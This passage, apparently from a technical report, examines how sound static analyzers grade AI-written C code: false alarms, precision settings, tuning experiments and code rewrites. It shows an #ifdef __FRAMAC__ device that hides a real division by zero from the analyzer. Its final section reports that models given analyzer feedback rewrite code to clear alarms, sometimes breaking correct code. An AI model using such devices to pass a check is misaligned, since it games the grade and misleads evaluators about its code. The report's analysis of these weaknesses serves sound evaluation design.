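The average number of alarms rises in proportion to program length, whether or not the alarms are linked. Scoring by alarm count also gives a batch of linked alarms more weight than the strictest rule does. For example, a correct program with five false alarms from one loop scores worse than a faulty program with a single true alarm.

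Dividing by the number of lines removes the direct effect of length, but it can change the ranking completely. Sabra and colleagues analyzed their Java programs with SonarQube, a bug finder that mostly reports problems of style and maintainability. Their totals give these averages:

| Model | Issues per task | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.63 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.48 | 22.8 |
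| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 1.16 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 0.88 | 32.4 |

The two columns rank the five models in exactly opposite orders. OpenCoder-8B writes the least code, so it has the fewest issues per task but the most per line. Both measures are valid for different purposes, but someone who needs a working program for each task has little reason to prefer a longer one because it has fewer alarms per line. Task difficulty has a similar effect. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) finds that several kinds of issue become more numerous on harder tasks, while their number per 100 lines stays level or falls.

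Monat and colleagues recommend measuring an analyzer's precision by its selectivity, the share of checks it proves. This measure accounts for the number of risky operations in a program rather than the number of lines. If p is constant, neither length nor grouping changes the average. But Mopsa counts a check again for each chain of function calls that reaches it, so a helper function that it analyzes imprecisely affects selectivity more if the program calls it from many places.

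Another problem with using the share to grade code is that real errors hardly affect it. Suppose every program has 100 checks and each faulty program contains one error. If p is 1% for both models, the model with 80% error-free programs would average 98.8%, and the one with 70% would average 98.7%. If the better model's p were 1.2% instead, its average would fall to 98.6% and it would rank below the other model.

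Some quality standards combine the rules. MathWorks' *Evaluate Polyspace Code Prover Results Against Software Quality Objectives* defines increasingly strict levels for a commercial analyzer of C and C++. The lowest level that uses the analyzer's proofs forbids definite errors unless a reviewer has justified them. An intermediate level also requires that the analyzer has proved, or a reviewer has justified, at least 90% of division-by-zero checks, 80% of overflow checks and 70% of invalid-pointer checks. The strictest level requires 100% for every type.

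A threshold below 100% prevents a few false alarms from failing a correct program. It can also let a faulty program pass if the analyzer reports its error only as a possible one. The pass rate is then no longer s(1 − f), and correcting it requires knowing both how often correct programs fail and how often faulty ones pass.

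## How precision settings and tuning change the verdict

The same correct program can fail at one precision setting and pass at another. A clean report is equally reliable at every setting, because these settings do not affect soundness. More precise settings usually remove false alarms but take longer. A grader has to decide how much time to spend on each program and who may adjust the settings.

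### Eva's precision levels

Eva's main control is `-eva-precision`, which takes a level from 0 to 11. By default, Eva runs at a precision between levels 0 and 1 so that a first analysis is fast. Choosing a level sets about a dozen other options to fixed values, which Eva prints at the start of the run. If the user sets one of these options separately, that value takes priority.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parf*, present a program that tunes Eva's options automatically. They also print the full list for level 3. These are the main entries:

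| Option | What it controls | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `-eva-auto-loop-unroll` | Eva follows each pass separately in simple loops with fewer passes than this | 64 |
| `-eva-slevel` | how many states Eva may keep apart at each point of the program | 35 |
| `-eva-partition-history` | how many earlier branching points Eva keeps apart after the branches end | 0 |
| `-eva-widening-delay` | how long Eva waits before it starts widening | 2 |
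| `-eva-ilevel` | how many integers Eva lists individually before it uses an interval | 24 |
| `-eva-plevel` | how many array cells Eva updates individually when the index is uncertain | 70 |
| `-eva-subdivide-non-linear` | how often Eva may split a range to evaluate an expression such as `x * x` | 60 |
| `-eva-domains` | which abstract domains Eva uses | main domain, equalities, gauges, symbolic locations |

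These values remove several of the false alarms described earlier. Splitting the range of `x` lets the analyzer prove that `x * x` is never negative, symbolic locations handle the test on `u[i]`, and gauges handle the pointer that advances with a loop counter. The false alarm on `t[y - x]` remains because level 3 does not switch on octagons.

A higher precision level can leave some limits below their defaults. Bühler and colleagues give 200 as the default for `-eva-plevel`, but level 3 sets it to 70. If a program writes to one of 100 possible cells and Eva can't tell which, it updates each cell individually by default but approximates at level 3.

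In the Skein hash library, a programmer can remove three of the default run's false alarms by writing `//@ loop unroll 4;` above the four-pass loop that fills the array, which makes Eva analyze each pass separately. Running Eva at level 3 instead removes all the alarms but one, without any change to the code. The remaining alarm is the true one about the hash that is too short, so higher levels do not remove it. Once the programmer requests the right length, Eva reports no alarms at level 3.

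A strict grader that used the default precision would fail both the faulty test program and the corrected one, because the false alarms in the library would remain. At level 3, it would fail only the faulty program.

### Why small edits can change the verdict

The option `-eva-slevel` sets how many states from different paths Eva can keep separate at each point of the program before it starts merging them. Bühler and colleagues compare this limit to fuel that loops and branches use up.

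The earlier pair of nested loops writes 1 into every cell of a table with five rows and ten columns. For each row, the program evaluates the inner loop's condition eleven times, ten times to continue and once to stop. That makes 55 evaluations, so a budget of 55 states gives the exact result. A budget of 28 covers only the first two rows, which use 22 states, and the first six cells of the third.

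Suppose a program fills this table and divides by its last cell. It passes with a budget of 55. If the programmer adds a sixth row, the inner condition runs 66 times, so the budget runs out before the last row and Eva raises a false alarm at the division. Adding an `if` inside the loop can also cause a false alarm, because its two branches may produce different states. In the worst case, the number of states doubles with each pass. Bühler and colleagues warn that a budget can also become too small after a change to a contract, another option or Eva's algorithms.

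Loop unrolling is more predictable. A `loop unroll` annotation applies to one loop and does not depend on the budget. If the number in the annotation is too small, Eva reports that it did not unroll the loop completely, and a number that is too large generally does no harm. Automatic unrolling needs no annotation, but it works only on simple loops and only up to a fixed number of passes. At level 3, Eva should unroll both loops in the example, since they have five and ten passes. If each row had 100 cells, the inner loop would exceed the limit of 64 passes, and the budget of 35 states would run out within the first row.

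The option `-eva-partition-history` delays merging branches throughout the program, and a `split` annotation does so at one place. By default, both delays end at the end of the function unless the calling function has some of its state budget left. The earlier example sets `d` to a positive number in one branch and a negative one in the other, then divides by `d`. If a programmer moves the branches into a helper function that returns `d`, Eva may merge the two cases at the return and raise the false alarm again.

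A user can also add abstract domains, for the whole program or only for chosen functions. Extra domains make the analysis slower, and Bühler and colleagues note that a new domain sometimes causes new alarms because it affects how Eva uses the state budget.

IKOS has comparable options that the user sets individually. `--domain` replaces the default intervals with another numerical domain, such as gauges. `--partitioning` keeps some cases separate, for example by a function's return value. `--widening-delay` sets how many passes IKOS makes over a loop before it starts widening, and `--narrowing-iterations` controls the passes that tighten the result afterwards.

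### When more precision adds alarms

More precise settings usually produce fewer alarms, and Parf's method assumes that they do. But there are exceptions, and widening is one cause. In this example, `coin` returns 0 or 1:

```c
x = coin();
while (more())
    x = 2;
r = t[x];   /* t has 3 cells */
```

A simple interval analyzer can give a better answer when it has less information. Suppose it uses the widening thresholds 4, 16, 64 and 256 and does no narrowing. If it has exact information about what `coin` returns, `x` starts between 0 and 1. The loop raises the upper bound to 2. Because the bound has grown, widening moves it to 4, and the analyzer raises a false alarm at the read. If the analyzer has only the range 0 to 2 for `coin`, `x` starts with that range. The loop does not enlarge it, so the analyzer does not widen it and raises no alarm. Eva would avoid this particular false alarm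 by listing the three values, but the same problem can occur with larger ranges.

Changes to an analyzer's algorithm can also have mixed results. *Taking out the Toxic Trash* (2025) tests a change to Goblint that was meant to recover lost precision. It helped on a considerable share of the test programs, but 19% had a net loss of precision, and for 12% the loss was substantial. These figures compare the values that Goblint computed, not its alarms, so they don't show how many verdicts would change.

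### Four ways of choosing settings, on the same programs

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of settings on 37 C programs from Frama-C's collection of open-source case studies, which range from 338 to 51,007 lines. They compared four strategies:

- Eva's default settings.
- The settings that Frama-C's developers supply with each case study.
- Escalation, which runs Eva at level 0, then level 1, and so on up to 11 until an hour has passed.
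- Parf, also with an hour per program.

Parf draws the value of each option at random from a distribution. At the start, for example, the limit for automatic unrolling comes from a distribution with an average of 10, and each extra domain is switched on with a probability of one half. Parf runs Eva with four sampled settings at once, then adjusts the distributions and repeats this up to seven times. It shifts towards settings that should produce fewer alarms if the runs finish, or towards settings that are more likely to finish if they fail.

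The first two columns below are calculated from the published results for each program. The times are averages per program.

| Strategy | Total alarms | Programs with no alarm | Time to find the setting | Time to analyze with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 12,481 | 0 of 37 | none | 9 s |
| Supplied with the case study | 11,047 | 0 of 37 | unknown human effort | 22 s |
| Escalation | 9,287 | 2 of 37 | 2,341 s | 465 s |
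| Parf | 9,062 | 3 of 37 | 1,316 s | 79 s |

Escalation removed about a quarter of the alarms, but only two programs became alarm-free. Scores would therefore improve a lot if the grader counted alarms, but almost not at all if it failed every program with an alarm. Wang and colleagues did not establish which of the remaining alarms were true, so some of the programs that still raise alarms may contain real errors.

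The effect of escalation also varied widely between programs, which the totals don't show. Escalation reduced the alarm count from 216 to 18 on `solitaire`, a small encryption program, but only from 208 to 198 on `x509-parser`, which reads security certificates. `x509-parser` has fewer alarms at the default settings, but `solitaire` has far fewer after escalation, even though neither program's code changed.

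Eva can prove more with tuned options than it does at its highest precision level. On the program `tutorials`, escalation reached level 11 and still left one alarm. Parf found a combination of options that left none, which proves that the last alarm was false.

Parf's advantage in time is smaller than it looks in the table. It ran four processes at once, so it may have used more computation in its 1,316 seconds than escalation did in its 2,341. Its search is also random, and Wang and colleagues ran it twice for half an hour on each program and kept the better result. It still did worse than escalation on a few programs, including `safestringlib`, where it left 356 alarms and escalation left 256.

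Parf also tuned six options in Mopsa, which could analyze 27 of the programs. The options included loop unrolling, the widening delay and the choice of numerical domain. On `debie1`, control software for a space instrument, the number of alarms fell from 8,245 to 5,656. On several other programs it did not change, and no program became free of alarms.

### What a time limit does

With the same one-hour limit for every program, escalation reached level 11 on 15 of the 37 programs but got no further than level 1 on seven. So the programs that were hardest to analyze received the least precise analysis. This can widen the gap between short and long programs, since long ones already have more checks that can go wrong.

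Escalation cut short by a time limit can also give more alarms than the default settings. On `gzip124`, a version of the compression tool gzip, the default settings gave 802 alarms, while escalation stopped at level 1 and gave 885. The lower array limit at low levels may be one reason, but Wang and colleagues do not identify the cause. The settings supplied by Frama-C's developers also gave more alarms than the default on `gzip124` (866) and on the text editor `kilo` (688, up from 523).

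Running only the most precise level avoids the repeated runs but risks getting no result. Wang and colleagues tested this on 454 tasks from the 2022 edition of SV-COMP, with 15 minutes of processor time per task:

| Strategy | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Alarms remain | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 11 only | 146 | 3 | 272 | 33 |
| Parf for half the time, then one run | 151 | 3 | 300 | 0 |

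Parf produced a result for every task, but only five more correct answers. Most of the tasks that had timed out ended with alarms. A strict grader would fail a program for either a timeout or an alarm, so removing the timeouts would barely change the pass rate.

### How Airbus got to zero

Astrée's history shows that tuning can remove many more false alarms when developers and users concentrate on one family of programs. Blanchet and colleagues chose a control program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that nearly every alarm was false. They picked an alarm, worked backwards to where Astrée had lost information, and then improved its treatment of a kind of statement, made widening less aggressive or, when necessary, designed a new domain. This reduced 1,200 false alarms to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the program. They do not report how many alarms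 each domain removed, except that the first version of the decision trees removed dozens.

All of that work was on the analyzer itself. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe the work left to its users at Airbus, who wanted to verify a flight-control program of about 200,000 lines after preprocessing. Each analysis took about six hours.

| Step | Alarms left |
|---|---|
| First analysis, with up to 15 passes of inner loops followed separately | 467 |
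| Astrée widens intervals half as often | 327 |
| Astrée analyzes each position in an interpolation table separately | 11 |
| End of the process | 0 |

Airbus traced some of the 467 alarms to `SYNC`, a piece of code used in many places in the program. When the input to one copy of `SYNC` was between about -5,000 and 6,700, Astrée computed a range of roughly -1 million to 1.4 million for the result. After a second copy, the range covered every number the type could hold. None of Astrée's existing options could prevent this. Airbus sent a small example to Astrée's developers, who found that the tool was widening too often and added an option to delay widening, which removed 140 alarms.

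The next problem was a function that estimates values between table entries. It divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the table that Delmas and Souyris examined, each entry exceeds the previous one by more than 1, so the difference is never zero. But Astrée computed the range of each entry separately and could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers added two directives to make Astrée analyze each table position separately. The alarms inside the function disappeared, along with many in code that used its results, and the total number of alarms fell by 316.

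Not all of the last 11 alarms were false. One concerned code like this, where `pm1` and `pm2` are hardware registers:

```c
if (pm1 < 25 || pm2 < 25)
    s = 9216.0;
else
    s = 460800.0 / (pm1 + pm2);
```

The sum may still be zero in the division despite the test, because the hardware can change the registers at any time and the program reads them again before dividing. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas describe another alarm from the same program, about the constant sum `0x80000000 + 0x38343031`, which is too large for the `int` that stores it. The C standard leaves the outcome to the compiler, so this alarm is disputed rather than false. More precision cannot remove either alarm, so someone has to change the code or what the analysis assumes about it.

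### How much the coding style helped

Souyris and Delmas explain why the Airbus programs' strict conventions suit Astrée. The programs perform their tasks in a fixed order, without interrupting one to start another. Their loops and branches are short and local. A maximum flight time limits the main loop, which keeps counters from growing forever. The programs also exclude recursion, so Astrée can analyze each function call in its own context.

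Other features of the code made the analysis harder. The generated code often stores the result of a test in a flag and uses the flag much later, and the main program has about 10,000 global variables. Nobody has measured how many alarms the restrictions prevented, so it's unclear how much of Astrée's success is due to them.

A second Airbus program, which converts messages between formats, lies on the edge of the family for which Astrée was designed, according to Delmas and Souyris. Astrée raised few false alarms on it, but one was hard to remove. The program takes a starting position and a number of entries from a table, and the two are linked so that it never reads past position 1118. Astrée combined the largest starting position with the largest number of entries, and so considered positions up to 1458 possible. With a directive to analyze each table row separately, Astrée found the right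 relation between the two numbers, but the alarm disappeared only after the developers improved how octagons and intervals exchange information.

The tuning may also stop working when the program changes. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change can make Astrée too imprecise again, and the supplier then has to adapt the tool. A benchmark of AI-written programs has this problem with every task, because each program is new and usually follows no such restrictions.

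### Fixed settings, escalation or tuning

The simplest policy is to analyze every program once at the same level. This takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but which correct programs pass depends on the level. Skein suggests that the default level is a poor choice, since level 3 removed all its false alarms. The grader should choose the level using separate programs before scoring any model, because a level chosen afterwards could be picked to favour a particular model.

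Escalation is better suited to grading, because a program needs only one clean report. If only the precision settings change between runs, rerunning a sound analyzer does not increase the risk of passing a faulty program by luck, as repeated attempts do in most kinds of testing. A clean report at level 2 is a proof even if level 3 raises an alarm. A grader should therefore keep the best result and stop at the first clean report.

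A grader can even combine reports that are not clean. Suppose one run raises an alarm only at operation A, and another raises one only at operation B. If an execution committed an error, nothing would have gone wrong before its first error, so both analyses would cover the state in which that error happened and raise an alarm at that operation. No operation has an alarm in both runs, so the program is free of run-time errors. This argument requires that both analyses finished, that they used the same starting conditions and correctness options, and that the grader treats unproved assertions as alarms.

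If no run gives a clean report, the grader should record why. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that uses Eva to check other tools' warnings about Android drivers. EVIDENT distinguishes a completed analysis that could not rule out the error from a failure to get a usable result.

Tuning each program by hand can remove the most alarms. On `debie1`, the Frama-C developers' own settings left 1 alarm, compared with 3 after escalation and 19 with Parf. But their settings did worse than escalation on most of the 37 programs, perhaps because they were also chosen for speed. Hand-tuning thousands of AI-written programs would be impractical, and the results would depend on who did it. If one model's programs got more tuning than another's, the two models' false-fail rates would differ for that reason alone.

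A policy that allows tuning also has to separate hints from facts. Hints such as `loop unroll` and `split` direct the analyzer's effort to particular places, and a bad one only wastes time. Facts are statements that the analyzer accepts without checking. In the Airbus analysis, engineers supplied the ranges of the sensor inputs, the maximum flight time, and the fact that a sine lies between -1 and 1. If such a statement is wrong, the program may contain an error even though the analyzer reports none.

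Eva uses loop invariants, which state what holds at the start of every pass, to limit widening, but it may be unable to prove them. Bühler and colleagues show a loop in which adding an invariant removes an alarm about an array but leaves the invariant unproved. A grader should treat an unproved invariant like any other unproved assertion.

### What to publish with a score

A statement such as "analyzed with Eva at level 3" is not enough to reproduce a score. The level stands for a list of values that may differ between versions, and the user may have overridden some of them. The audit file described earlier records correctness options, so the precision options need to be recorded separately.

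| What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the analyzer | changes to its algorithms can add or remove alarms |
| Full list of option values, as printed by the tool | a level does not show what the user overrode |
| Source code as analyzed, with all annotations and stubs | a single `loop unroll` can remove several alarms |
| Order of the levels and the rule for choosing a result | the last run is not always the best |
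| Time and memory limits, processor, and number of parallel processes | a faster machine may reach a higher level |
| Final setting and outcome for each program | others can repeat the decisive run without the search |
| Random seed, if a tuner uses one | another search may find a different setting |

The final setting makes a pass quick to check. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Parf needed 22 minutes on average to find a setting, but repeating the analysis with that setting took 79 seconds. Anyone with the same version of the tool can confirm a clean report, even on a slower machine, as long as they let the analysis finish. Failures under a time limit are harder to reproduce, because a faster computer might have completed one more level and the program might have passed.

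## Programs that behave alike and are graded differently

A programmer can often remove a false alarm by rewriting the code instead of changing the analyzer's settings. Two programs that do the same thing can therefore get different grades.

### A loop that no setting can save

Bühler and colleagues give a pair of functions that are meant to set several variables to 52. This is a shortened version with three variables:

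```c
int a, b, c;

void init_non_analyzable(void) {
    for (int *p = &a; p <= &c; p++)
        *p = 52;
}

void init_analyzable(void) {
    a = 52;
    b = 52;
    c = 52;
}
```

The first function works only if the compiler places the variables next to each other in memory, in the order they are declared. Eva treats each variable as a separate block of memory and pointer arithmetic as never leading from one block to another. It therefore raises alarms on the first function whatever the precision setting, and no one can prove those alarms false.

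These alarms are true, because the function also breaks the rules of C. The standard defines `<=` between two pointers only if they point into the same object, so the first test of `p <= &c` is already undefined. The standard also allows `p` to move one position past `a` but does not allow the program to write there. If a compiler places `c` before `a`, the loop will probably end at once and set nothing. The second function fixes a real error, even though both functions may print the same values on the programmer's machine.

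In the pairs that follow, both versions are correct.

### Four rewrites that remove false alarms

**A check that never triggers.** In the earlier widening example, Eva raises a false alarm at `table[y]` because its range for `y` extends to 256 instead of 200. One extra line removes the alarm:

```c
if (y > 200) return -1;
r = table[y];
```

The check lowers the upper limit of the analyzer's range for `y` back to 200, which restores the precision lost to widening. It adds one comparison, which rarely matters outside a heavily used loop. It harms clarity more, because a reader will wonder how `y` could exceed 200, callers have to handle an error that cannot happen, and no test can make the `return` run.

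**A fixed array in place of allocated memory.** This program stores four numbers in separate blocks:

```c
int *p[4];
for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++) {
    p[i] = malloc(sizeof(int));
    if (!p[i]) return -1;
    *p[i] = i + 1;
}
r = 100 / *p[3];
```

Because Eva describes all the blocks together by default, it raises a false alarm at the division. With an array, each number has its own cell:

```c
int a[4];
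for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
    a[i] = i + 1;
r = 100 / a[3];
```

At level 3, Eva follows the four passes separately and finds that `a[3]` is 4. The two versions give the same result whenever the allocations succeed, and the array version is faster because it never calls `malloc`. But the array's size is fixed, so a program that reads input of any length would have to reject long inputs or reserve more memory than it usually needs.

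**A local copy.** Eva's main domain raises a false alarm on `if (u[i] < 8) t[u[i]] = 2;` because it has no separate description for the cell `u[i]`. It does have one for a local variable:

```c
unsigned k = u[i];
if (k < 8)
    t[k] = 2;
```

The version with a local copy runs just as fast and is arguably easier to read, but the copy goes out of date if other code changes `u[i]` in the meantime. With hardware registers, that is an advantage. The Airbus code tested `pm1` and `pm2` and then read them again to divide by their sum. Local copies would have fixed a real error there by guaranteeing that the program divides by the values it tested.

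In *IKOS: Sound Static Program Analysis*, another set of slides, Arthaud copies a function pointer into a local variable `fun` and adds a statement that `fun` is one of four named functions, so that IKOS can analyze the call. IKOS accepts the statement without checking it. If the pointer can also point to a fifth function, IKOS may miss errors in that function.

**A counted loop in place of a moving pointer.** In an example from Bühler and colleagues, `t` has 15 cells and `c` is between 1 and 9:

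```c
int *p = t;
while (1) {
    *(++p) = 1;
    if (p >= t + c)
        break;
}
```

The loop fills `t[1]` to `t[c]`, which is safe. But Eva's range for `p` extends to `t[15]`, one cell past the end, so it raises a false alarm at the write. A loop with a counter does the same work:

```c
for (int i = 1; i <= c; i++)
    t[i] = 1;
```

Widening enlarges the range at the start of a pass. The pointer loop writes before it tests, so the enlarged range reaches the write. The counted loop tests first, which cuts `i` back to at most 9. A modern compiler will usually make both loops equally fast, but the counted loop is less general because it needs the number of cells in advance. A C string has no stored length, only a null character at the end, so counting its characters first means reading the string twice.

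### A counter that changes the verdict

Even an edit unrelated to the operation that triggers an alarm can affect the analysis. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) describes a loop that sets `i` to 0 or 1 in each pass. An interval analysis finds this range if it delays widening by one step. Suppose the programmer then adds a second variable, `j`, which counts how many passes in a row have set `i` to 0. The new variable has no effect on `i`.

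A polyhedral analysis describes the possible pairs of `i` and `j` as a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, n), where n grows with every pass. The triangle's sloping side moves as n grows, so widening discards it, which leaves `i` with no upper limit. If the program reads `t[i]` from a two-cell array, the analyzer raises a false alarm.

Some alternatives to widening can find a stable range without this weakness. In another of Monniaux's examples, `i` starts at 0 and each pass may add 1. The program resets `i` to 0 when it exceeds 42, then asserts that `i` is below 1000. Widening followed by one narrowing step gives the range 0 to 999, which is not enough to prove the assertion for the next pass. But the range from 0 to h is stable for every h from 42 to 999. Monniaux shows that one can write this condition as an equation and have a solver find the smallest solution, 42, which proves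 the assertion.

Such a method finds the best stable range that the domain can express, so its result does not depend on how widening proceeds. The result still depends on the domain, which may suit one way of writing the program better than another.

### What theory says about equivalent programs

In *Analyzing Program Analyses* (2015), Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato study the programs that an analysis handles exactly. Let α(X) be the most precise description that covers a set X of states, and let P♯ be the analyzer's version of the program P. The analysis of P is exact, or "complete", if for every set X of starting states

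α(P(X)) = P♯(α(X))

On the left, the program runs on the real states and the analyzer describes only the results. On the right, the analyzer works with descriptions from the start. If the two sides are equal, the analyzer loses only what its domain cannot express.

When an analysis is exact for a program, every alarm about the program's final state is true, provided that the domain can express the condition being checked. An interval can express `i < 10` but not "`d` is any number except zero", so an exact interval analysis can still raise a false alarm at a division. In the earlier example, where `d` is between -50 and -1 or between 1 and 51, the best possible interval is from -50 to 51. The alarm at the division is false because that interval includes zero, although `d` is never zero.

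One of their examples uses an analyzer that records only whether each variable is positive, negative or zero:

```c
y = 2; z = 3; x = y * z;              /* version 1 */
y = 2; z = 3; x = y * (z - 1) + y;    /* version 2 */
```

Both versions set `x` to 6. In version 1, the analyzer multiplies two positive numbers and concludes that `x` is positive. In version 2, it subtracts 1 from a positive number, which could give zero, so it can't determine the sign. If the program then computes `100 / x`, the analyzer falsely warns of division by zero only in version 2.

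Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that only two trivial kinds of analysis are exact for every program, one that keeps all information and one that always returns "don't know". For any other analysis, no procedure can list all the programs that the analysis handles exactly, or all those that it doesn't. No automatic test can therefore separate the two groups for every program, although their proof rules can be used to identify some programs that the analysis handles exactly.

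Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, in *Abstract Extensionality* (2020), go further and prove that every nontrivial analysis gives different results for some pair of equivalent programs. They illustrate the problem with two countdowns:

```c
x = 10; while (x > 0) x = x - 1;      /* version 1 */
x = 10; while (x > 1) x = x - 2;      /* version 2 */
```

Both versions end with `x` at 0. An interval analysis without widening finds this for version 1. For version 2, it finds that `x` is between 0 and 10 at the start of a pass and at most 1 when the loop ends, so it concludes that `x` is 0 or 1. A later division by `1 - x` would therefore cause a false alarm only in version 2. Eva should avoid this false alarm because it can also record that `x` is even, but the theorem guarantees that Eva also treats some pairs differently.

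For most standard domains, a program can even add the imprecision automatically. This example, simplified from one by Bruni and colleagues, always adds 1 to `x`:

```c
if (x == 1 || x == 3) {
    if (x != 1 && x != 3) x = 0;      /* never runs */
    else x = x + 1;
} else x = x + 1;
```

Suppose `x` starts as 1 or 3, and the program sets `x = 0` only if `x` is 2. An interval analyzer records the starting range as 1 to 3, which includes 2, so it cannot prove that `x = 0` never runs. It computes a final range of 0 to 4, although the real results are 2 and 4, and reports a false alarm if the program then divides by `x`.

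Removing false alarms is much harder than adding them. Bruni and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many domains, no procedure can turn every program into an equivalent one that the analysis handles exactly. Their proof uses the halting problem. An exact analysis of a program that never ends would report that no state reaches the last line. If the analysis always finishes, we could use such a procedure to decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

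In *Elusive but Coverable*, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) ask the same question for one fixed set of starting states, which is closer to how a grader works. Again, no procedure can list all the programs that the analysis handles exactly. But a computer can list some of them, such that every program the analysis handles exactly behaves the same as at least one on the list. Their transformations may change what a program does, so this is not a method for repairing code.

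These results show that choosing a better analyzer cannot make a grader's verdicts independent of coding style. They do not show how often two ordinary ways of writing a program get different verdicts, which has to be measured.

### The case for rewriting code that confuses the analyzer

Some engineers see this dependence on style as useful because they think code a tool can check is better code. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed ten rules for safety-critical C. The tenth requires developers to turn on all compiler warnings, run at least one strong static analyzer every day, and leave no warnings. Even when a warning is false, the rule says developers should rewrite the code that triggered it.

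Holzmann's reason is that developers often dismiss a warning as false and discover much later that it was true. The Skein example supports this, because its one true alarm had the same wording as a false one. If a team has removed all the false alarms, it will notice when a true one appears.

Several of the other rules also make a sound analyzer's work easier:

| Holzmann's rule | Source of imprecision it removes |
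|---|---|
| No recursion | unchecked contracts or arbitrary results for recursive calls |
| A fixed upper limit on every loop | merged passes, if the limit is low enough to follow each pass |
| No memory allocation after initialization | one description for many blocks |
| No function pointers | uncertainty about which function a call reaches |

Holzmann reported encouraging results from experimental use at the laboratory but gave no measurements. He also did not write the tenth rule specifically for sound analyzers. He argued that the best tools of the time gave accurate messages, and the effort needed to follow the rule depends on that accuracy. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Eva's default settings produced an average of 337 alarms per program. Rewriting code until all of them disappeared would be a major project, and each change could introduce a new error.

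### When rewriting makes code worse

Rewriting a program to satisfy an analyzer can fill it with dead checks, hide logic errors and penalize legitimate techniques. Opponents of such rewriting raise these objections, but they don't apply to every rewrite.

Holzmann's rules encourage some checks that should never trigger. For example, a loop over a linked list needs an explicit limit, and the function must return an error if the loop exceeds it. Functions should also contain at least two assertions on average, each with a recovery action. But an assertion does not comply if a tool can prove that it never fails. If someone wrote the check on `y > 200` as such an assertion, it would comply only until a more precise analyzer proved that it can never fail.

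Whether a check hides a logic error depends on what the check does. Suppose the programmer mistypes `y = 2*i` as `y = 3*i`, so that `y` can reach 300. Without a check, Eva raises a true alarm. Adding either `if (y > 200) return -1;` or `if (y > 200) y = 200;` removes the alarm. With the first check, the caller at least gets an error code, but with the second, the program silently reads the wrong cell. A grade based on run-time errors gives both checked versions full marks, so it needs functional tests alongside it.

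Arthaud's slides on IKOS contain examples for both sides. One recommendation is to avoid code that keeps its progress in a status variable, like this simplified version:

```c
ok = open_file();
if (ok == TRUE) ok = check_name();
if (ok == TRUE) ok = write_data();
return ok;
```

After each `if`, the analyzer merges the successful and failed cases. Returning as soon as a step fails keeps the failed case out of the code that follows, and most readers would find it clearer. But this rewrite can change what the program does, because the recommended version tests `!ok` where the original tests `ok == TRUE`. If a function returns 2, the original stops and the new version continues.

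Early returns also only postpone the problem, because the analyzer merges all the cases when the function ends. This made IKOS imprecise on initialization functions that return an error code. Arthaud suggests adding `exit(0)` to each failure branch as a temporary workaround, but calls this ugly. The program then quits and reports success to the operating system, and the function's caller cannot respond to the failure. The analysis also no longer covers what the original program would do after a failed start. The proper solution was to change IKOS to keep the cases separate, which its partitioning option can now do. Developers who had rewritten their programs would have been left with worse code because of a temporary limitation of the tool.

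Another recommendation is to use `size_t` or `int` instead of a 16-bit type for loop counters, since C's conversions between integer sizes make IKOS less precise. On a small processor, a wider counter can be slower, and `int` can even be unsafe. If `int` has 16 bits and the loop has to count to 40,000, the signed counter overflows after 32,767, while the original unsigned 16-bit counter would have worked.

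The library function `memmove` shows how a tool can penalize a legitimate technique. It copies a block of memory correctly even if the source and destination overlap, so it must choose whether to copy forwards or backwards. Bühler and colleagues note that it typically chooses by comparing the two addresses. If the blocks belong to different variables, the comparison is undefined, just as in `init_non_analyzable`. In practice the result of the comparison doesn't matter then, because blocks that do not overlap can safely be copied in either direction.

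A portable version could copy everything to a temporary buffer first, but this takes more time and memory. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that portable code can be significantly slower or larger, and that embedded developers often choose non-portable code. Eva therefore follows common practice on many points that the standard leaves open. For `memmove`, a grader would do better to have a policy of accepting the comparison than to require a slower function.

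Holzmann's rule works best when a rewrite would improve the code anyway, as with the local copy and most early returns. It depends on developers knowing about the rule and seeing the warnings. A model that writes a program once, without seeing the analyzer's output, can't revise the code in response to warnings. If a grader wants code that follows these restrictions, the task description should include them. Otherwise the grade partly measures whether the model's usual coding style happens to suit the analyzer.

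### Changes that only the analyzer sees

Frama-C's developers mostly adapt the analysis to the program. According to the README for Frama-C's open-source case studies, which Wang and colleagues used, the maintainers try to keep each program close to the original. They usually add separate files with settings and stubs, for example to supply command-line arguments or replace missing functions. They change benchmarks and test suites more freely. The collection serves partly to test Frama-C itself, so its maintainers have a reason to keep awkward code that a product team might rewrite.

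When the maintainers do have to edit a program, they often put the change between `#ifdef __FRAMAC__` and `#endif`. Frama-C then reads the changed code, while an ordinary compiler skips it. This avoids any cost in speed, but the proof applies only to the version that Frama-C reads. The same device can hide a real error:

```c
int average(int sum, int n) {
#ifdef __FRAMAC__
    if (n <= 0) return 0;
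#endif
    return sum / n;
}
```

Eva raises no alarm on this function, but the compiled program divides by zero when `n` is 0. A grader should therefore reject any submission that mentions `__FRAMAC__`, or make sure the analyzer and the compiler receive the same code.

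## What models do when analyzer reports are their feedback

A model that sees an analyzer's report can revise its program until the alarms are gone. Some revisions fix errors, but others only change correct code to remove a false alarm, and some of these changes break the code. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment by Lunghi and colleagues. It used Python and two analyzers that are not sound, so only part of it applies to Eva.

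### Fewer alerts, but little gain in security

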